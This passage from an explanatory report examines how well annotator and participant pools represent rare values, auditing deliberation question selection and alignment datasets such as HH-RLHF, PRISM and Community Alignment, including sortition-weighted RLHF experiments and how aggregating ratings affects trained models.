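De and colleagues used *justified representation*, which entitles groups to questions much as the principle described earlier entitles them to panel seats. If n people propose questions and the experts answer k, each group of n/k people is entitled to one. The selection fails if, for some such group, a rejected question is closer to every member's own question than any selected question is to any member's. They measured closeness with a language model, much as Mahajan did, so they inferred participants' preferences without asking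 them.

The score is the size of the largest dissatisfied group divided by n/k, the number of participants per answered question. A score of 1 or more is a failure. In the first session, 57 people proposed questions and the experts answered eight, so a group of about seven deserved a question. The largest dissatisfied group had six members, which gives a score of 0.84. In the worst session, with 293 people and 11 questions, the score was 2.23, equivalent to a dissatisfied group of about 60.

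The moderators' selections failed in six of the 12 sessions, but they did better than random selection in nine. Random selections averaged above 1 in every session. A program that searched for the best combination of participants' own questions found selections that scored between 0.24 and 0.53, so fairer selections were available each time.

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applies the same principle, justified representation, to ranking online comments about campus protests. Requiring it made the top comments significantly more representative without reducing other measures of the conversation's quality.

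However, passing this test is almost no evidence that a selection covers rare values. In the session with 293 people, about three would hold a value held by 1% of participants, which is too few to make a selection fail, since that takes 27. Organisers should therefore publish all the rejected questions and check whether any raise a concern that no selected question covers.

### What no audit can show

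Auditors can compare participants with the population only on characteristics that somebody has recorded. Chasalow and Levy explain why a sample cannot match its population on every variable at once. Nobody can check every variable, and the match would also have to hold for every combination of variables.

The statistician Margaret Hogg favored random selection because she thought it alone justifies inferring "representativeness where no test is possible" from tested characteristics. That inference is sound for people invited at random, but much weaker for the pool left after 96% of them decline, since their reasons for declining may be related to what they value.

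The independent interviews in the fourth step can reach some of the people who declined, but only if researchers know whom to look for and those people are willing to talk. If former prisoners hide a belief from officials, interviewers and one another, every step of the audit will give the same result as if nobody held it.

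## What the annotator pools of alignment datasets miss

By the time anyone audits a dataset used to train an AI model, the people who rated the model's answers have usually moved on to other work, so auditors can't ask them about views they didn't share. Auditors have to rely on the developer's description of how many annotators there were, where they lived, how the developer found them and what they said about themselves. These descriptions range from detailed tables to almost nothing.

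### From 40 contractors to thousands of annotators

The early pools were small. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Anthropic used 115 annotators for HH-RLHF, an early public dataset of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, and Zhang and colleagues report that 28 of them supplied most of the comparisons. If 1% of people hold a value, a random group of 115 has a 69% chance of including at least one of them, and a random group of 28 has a 25% chance. HH-RLHF contains 169,352 comparisons, over six times as many as PRISM, the dataset of chatbot conversations mentioned earlier, but PRISM's came from 13 times as many people.

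OpenAssistant's organisers opened a website where anyone could write and rate chatbot conversations. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed, but about 89% of those who answered the organisers' survey were men.

More recently, researchers have recruited people from particular populations. For example, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) paid people in the United States and Germany to rate answers about gender for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*.

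| Dataset | People | Countries | Languages | Recruitment | Recorded characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 | Several | Almost entirely English | Contractors | Answers to a voluntary survey |
| HH-RLHF | 115 | United States | English | Paid crowdworkers | None released with the comparisons |
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 | Open to anyone online | 35, mainly English and Spanish | Unpaid volunteers | Answers to a voluntary survey |
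| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 | 99% English | Paid crowdworkers | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, location |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 5 | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | Data-labelling company | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, political orientation |
| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 | 2 | English, German | Paid participants from the website Prolific | Age, gender, ethnicity, political orientation, country |

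OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide for *Collective alignment: public input on our Model Spec* (August 2025) and used the results to revise its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. A value that only a few people raised can affect a model's answers if it is added to such a document, but OpenAI's staff decide which suggestions to adopt.

A dataset can cover many countries but include few people from each. PRISM includes 473 people in two samples matched to the US and UK populations, which leaves at most 1,027 people for the other 73 countries, an average of about 14 each. A random group of 14 has a 13% chance of including someone with a value that 1% of their country holds. Community Alignment covers only five countries but has at least 505 people from each, so it is much better suited to finding a value specific to, say, Brazil.

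### What PRISM's participants asked for

PRISM is unusual because its creators also asked each participant to write two to five sentences about how an AI model should always behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed all 1,500 answers in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of participants requested, and it came up in only 49% of answers.

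People who used the same word often wanted different things. Some who asked for truthfulness wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted the model to include unpopular views. Participants also disagreed about how human a model should seem and how strictly it should refuse requests. Many distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do if asked, which a choice between two answers can't convey.

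The open question gives rare values a limited chance to appear. The answers averaged 40 words, and the median participant completed the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. If 1% of the 1,500 participants hold a value and one in ten of them would mention it in such a short answer, the chance that at least one participant mentions it is about 78%.

Someone looking for that value would still have to read the original answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted them using an existing list of basic values and added two categories that came up often: wanting the model to seem human and wanting a relationship with it. A request that appeared once or twice would go into a broader category. Even with broad categories, two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

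The researchers also tried letting a language model build its own list of categories as it read the answers. The list was useful at first, but as the model read more, the categories became too broad or repeated one another. This would be a serious problem in a search for rare values, because a model that reads a refugee's request late in the process may put it in a category that already covers almost everything.

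### How Community Alignment corrected its first wave

Zhang and colleagues compared the preferences of 15,000 people with those of language models. YouGov recruited these people to match each country's adults by age, gender, education and region. A data-labelling company separately hired the 3,603 annotators for the Community Alignment dataset, at $28 to $90 an hour, and they were much less representative.

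Zhang and colleagues wanted the annotators to match each country's users of generative AI, except on ethnicity, for which they used national figures. This target excluded people who avoid AI or have never had the chance to use it.

The company collected the first wave of comparisons in April and May 2025. Men made up 78% of the Indian annotators, and several countries had few older annotators. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff helped them by video call. A second wave in September and October focused on groups underrepresented in the first, and reduced the overall share of men among Indian annotators to 69%.

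Zhang and colleagues then used LEXIMIN, the panel selection method, to choose a balanced subset of annotators from each country. The next table shows the share of annotators aged 55 and over.

| Country | First wave | Both waves | Balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.3% | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| Italy | 4.2% | 8.9% | 16.2% |
| United States | 9.9% | 12.2% | 18.0% |

The balanced subsets contain 2,215 people. They match the targets for age, gender and ethnicity to within five percentage points, except that the shares of people aged 55 and over in France and Italy are off by five to ten points. The subsets do not necessarily resemble the general public. For example, older people make up 5.9% of the Indian participants, which is close to the target because few older Indians use AI, but far below their share of Indian adults.

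Balancing also leaves out 1,388 annotators, including more than half of those in France. The balanced subsets are useful to a developer estimating how common a preference is among AI users. The full dataset is better for finding rare values, because an annotator dropped to balance age and gender may be the only one who holds a particular value.

The subsets don't correct for education, which Zhang and colleagues had hoped to balance but found the hardest characteristic to match. In the first wave, only 1.1% of Indian annotators and 3.9% of American annotators had no education beyond secondary school, compared with more than a third of all adults in the United States. The first balanced subsets raised these shares only to 2.4% and 7.1%.

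A political imbalance also remained. In the first American wave, 33% of annotators described themselves as left-leaning and 17% as right-leaning. In the balanced subset drawn from that wave, the figures were 37% and 17%, so balancing by age, gender and ethnicity slightly widened the gap.

The language requirement probably excluded many more people. Although 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, all annotators had to read their instructions and write their explanations in English. Suppose 1% of Brazilian adults hold a value that people mostly learn through poverty, but only 0.1% of those who know English hold it. A random sample of 703 Brazilian adults, the number of Brazilians in the dataset, would almost certainly include someone who holds the value, but a sample of the same size drawn only from those who know English would have about a 50% chance of including one.

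Quality checks may have removed others. Zhang and colleagues excluded more than 350 annotators, some for failing tests in which only one answer was relevant to the request. Staff also judged the annotators' written explanations, so a careful person who writes poor English could look careless.

### Developers stopped describing their annotators

Despite these gaps, researchers know far more about PRISM and Community Alignment than about the private datasets behind most leading models. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents from 2022 to August 2025 about six model series: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Chalkidis asked ten questions about each series, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its annotators.

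The documents usually explained the rating task, such as whether annotators compared answers or edited them. They gave much less information about who the annotators were, how the developer trained them and how their backgrounds might have affected the ratings. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites this audit for the stronger conclusion that after 2022 the developers of major models "virtually stopped reporting" on annotators' backgrounds and training.

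The industry as a whole may be doing worse than the audit suggests. Chalkidis left out the French company Mistral because its documents contained almost nothing useful about alignment, so the audit covers some of the better-documented developers.

Part of the reason may be that developers now get many ratings from language models instead of people. But someone still has to choose the principles those models apply, and Chalkidis found that the documents were often unclear about who had done so. Another likely reason is commercial secrecy, since a company that recruits annotators with rare experiences may not want its competitors to know how it finds them.

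Missing documentation doesn't show that a pool was narrow. A developer could have recruited 10,000 people from 80 countries, including hundreds of former prisoners, and published nothing about them. Outsiders can't tell that pool from a pool of 40 contractors, so they can't calculate a detection probability for either.

Xu and colleagues recommend that developers define the population they want to represent, set quotas, recruit through several channels, record annotators' backgrounds and release each person's ratings. HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated answers, at first included only average scores, and the individual scores were added later. The individual scores make a large difference to anyone looking for dissent, because an average of 3.2 from five people could come from four scores of 4 and one of 0, or from four scores of 3 and one of 4.

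### Drawing a representative panel from PRISM

If a dataset records annotators' characteristics, a developer can try to correct an unbalanced pool before training. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested this on PRISM by treating its raters as a pool of volunteers for a citizens' assembly.

The LEXIMIN algorithm selected a panel to resemble US adults from the 1,394 raters who had supplied usable comparisons. The quotas covered age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status, with a tolerance of 10%, so a group that makes up 20% of adults had to get between 18% and 22% of the seats. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

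Groups with few people in the pool limit the size of such a panel. Suppose a group makes up 20% of adults and must fill at least 18% of the seats, but has only 27 people in the pool. The panel can't have more than 27/0.18 = 150 members, however many other people are available. With seven characteristics, several groups can be in short supply at once.

The panel met its quotas, but only 56 of its 145 members lived in the United States, while 27 lived in Britain and 62 elsewhere. An American and a Kenyan of the same age, religion and education may have had very different experiences with the police or with paying for medical care.

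Small groups had little protection. Sana and colleagues set no quota for people who answered "other" or "prefer not to say", because doing so could have made a valid panel impossible. With a 10% tolerance, a quota for any group of about 1% would also require between 1.3 and 1.6 of the 145 seats. No whole number lies in that range, so organisers would have to round the limits or drop the quota.

If a rare value is unrelated to the seven characteristics, chance determines whether the panel includes anyone who holds it. If 1% of the population holds a value, a random group of 145 people has a 23% chance of including none of them. If the value were equally common among PRISM's raters, about 14 people in the full pool would hold it, and selecting the panel would exclude most of them.

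### Training on the panel or reweighting everyone

Sana and colleagues used the selection results in two ways:

- *Hard Panel* trains the model only on comparisons from the 145 selected people. Each person has equal influence, whether they supplied five comparisons or 50.
- *Soft Panel* keeps all 1,394 raters but gives each one influence in proportion to their chance of a seat.

Since the chances of selection add up to 145, a rater's share of the influence under Soft Panel is

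share of influence = chance of a seat / 145

Someone with a 50% chance of a seat therefore has 0.34% of the influence, and someone with a 10% chance has 0.07%. Hard Panel gives the same result on average. The first person would be on half of all panels drawn, with 1/145 (0.69%) of the influence each time, which averages to 0.34%. Sana and colleagues prove that Hard Panel's whole training objective, averaged over every panel the lottery could draw, equals Soft Panel's.

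Hard Panel is riskier for a rare value, because the only person in the pool who holds it would have either 0.69% of the influence or none. Soft Panel would always include that person, but probably with too little influence to change the model noticeably.

The researchers compared both methods with training on all of PRISM's raters, and with training on 230 raters from PRISM's own US sample. They used three Llama models of different sizes. To test the models, they had GPT-5.2 write 40 questions about each of the 75 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, the public consultation described earlier, and then rank the models' answers to each question five times.

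| Comparison, largest model | How often the first model's answer ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Hard Panel against all raters | 62% |
| Hard Panel against the US sample | 58% |
| Soft Panel against all raters | 52% |

The order was the same for all three model sizes: Hard Panel, the US sample, Soft Panel, all raters and, last, the model with no further training. Sana and colleagues conclude that more representative ratings brought the models closer to the public's principles.

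The results support this less clearly than they seem to. If resembling the US population caused the improvement, Soft Panel should have done roughly as well as Hard Panel, since the two have the same objective on average. But it barely beat the model trained on all raters. Some of that small lead may come from Soft Panel's correction for some people supplying more comparisons than others, which the training on all raters lacked.

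Repetition could also have helped the two smaller groups. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so training went through Hard Panel's 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, but through the full set of 57,750 only twice. Sana and colleagues checked this by training the two smaller groups' models for fewer steps, until they had changed about as much as the others. The models' order stayed the same and the gaps between them shrank only slightly, so repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But Sana and colleagues drew only one panel for the main experiment, and a different 145 people might have produced a better or worse model.

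The test also can't show whether the method protects rare values. Collective Constitutional AI turned only statements with very broad support into principles, so a model could ignore every value held by only 1% of the public and still rank first.

### How the pool changes the model

Ali and colleagues tested the effect of the annotator pool more directly by training separate models on ratings from different groups. Each of their 1,095 participants rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers all came from the same set of 1,761 about gender, so the groups' ratings could not differ because participants had chosen different topics.

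Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. (These percentages come from a regression for ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not the number of points on the scale.)

Ali and colleagues then trained models on equal numbers of ratings from each group and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the emotional awareness score by about five percentage points, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by almost as much. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about three and a half points. All three differences are averages over seven models and were statistically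 significant.

So the composition of the pool affects the model, at least when developers replace one large group with another. The experiment does not show that some groups give better ratings, because GPT-4o-mini judged every model by a single standard of emotional awareness, which may be closer to that of white or liberal participants. The researchers would have had to ask Black users to find out whether they prefer a model trained on Black participants' ratings.

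The members of each group were also far from unanimous. Agreement on their toxicity ratings was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale similar to the one used for PRISM's open answers. Women or conservatives added to a pool therefore won't all share the same view.

Replacing all of one group's ratings with another's changed the average scores by three to five points. If the effect were proportional, a value held by 1% of raters would change them by 0.05 points at most, which is too little for this kind of test to detect. A developer would instead have to test the model on requests where the value matters, such as messages from people who are seriously ill.

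How developers handle disagreement had a larger effect than who took part. Participants who rated the same answer disagreed about 85% of the time. Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity ratings that they had combined in different ways:

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each answer | 0.229 |
| Use the majority rating | 0.158 |
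| Keep only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. It also supplied about three times as many ratings, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the result, since averaging did much better than majority voting even though both produce a single rating per answer. The last row is less informative because requiring full agreement removed about 85% of the answers, leaving the model little to learn from.

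The minority in this experiment was often one rater in three, a much larger share than one in 100. Still, the result suggests that recruiting a varied pool achieves little if the developer then combines the ratings in a way that removes the variety.

### Missing people and missing records

A group that is missing from a pool is easy to confuse with a group that nobody asked about, but the two problems need different solutions.

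| What the records show | Examples | Possible solution |
|---|---|---|
| The group is present but scarce | People with little formal education in Community Alignment; conservatives and older adults in Ali and colleagues' study | Recruit more of them, or give their ratings more weight |
| Recruitment excluded the group | People who speak no English in PRISM and Community Alignment; people who do not use the internet in any of the online datasets | Consult them separately, in another language or in person |
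| Nobody recorded membership of the group | Disabled people, refugees, former prisoners | Ask about the experience |

Weighting responses can help represent groups that are scarce in the annotator pool, but not people whom recruitment excluded. Most people now in prison were probably excluded, since prisons rarely let inmates do paid work on the open internet.

When a dataset does not record whether annotators belong to a group, such as disabled people or former prisoners, we cannot tell whether that group is over- or underrepresented. Suppose 3% of adults have been in prison. A random sample of 3,603 people would include about 108 of them, but Community Alignment might include 30, 108 or 300. Online rating work could attract former prisoners because other employers turn them away, or identity checks could discourage them from applying. People whose illness keeps them at home may also be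 more common among online workers than in the population.

Developers could ask annotators which experiences they have had, but a list of experiences would leave out any that the developers didn't think of. It should therefore end with an open question, such as whether anything uncommon has happened to the annotator that affects how they want an AI system to behave. An annotator might then mention that they translated for their parents as a child.

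If a developer publishes the answers, an annotator's age, country, religion and history of exile could identify them, especially alongside conversations about their life. Sana and colleagues raise similar concerns about using demographic data in training. The developer can reduce this risk by publishing only how many annotators had each experience and letting approved researchers study the individual ratings under supervision.

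### Claims the data cannot support

Percentages from these datasets describe the people who took part, not the public. If 2% of PRISM's participants asked for a particular behaviour, that doesn't mean 2% of people in 75 countries want it, because the participants were English-speaking online workers who wrote down whatever came to mind first. Community Alignment's balanced subsets are better for comparing AI users of different ages, but not for comparing people with different levels of education.

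A value may also be present even if the ratings show no sign of it. A refugee's concern about storing relatives' names can affect a rating only if a conversation raises the subject and the available answers treat it differently. Suppose 200 of Community Alignment's annotators had seen such a choice and none had acted on the concern. By the 3/n rule, at most about 1.5% of similar annotators would act on it. If no annotator saw such a choice, the dataset's 233,319 comparisons provide no evidence about the concern.

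A commercial model doesn't necessarily have the same gaps as the public datasets, because its developer may have used other annotators, ratings from another model, or a set of written principles. Outsiders can test how the model handles a known value, but without a description of the developer's process, they can't tell whether the developer never heard of the value or considered and rejected it.
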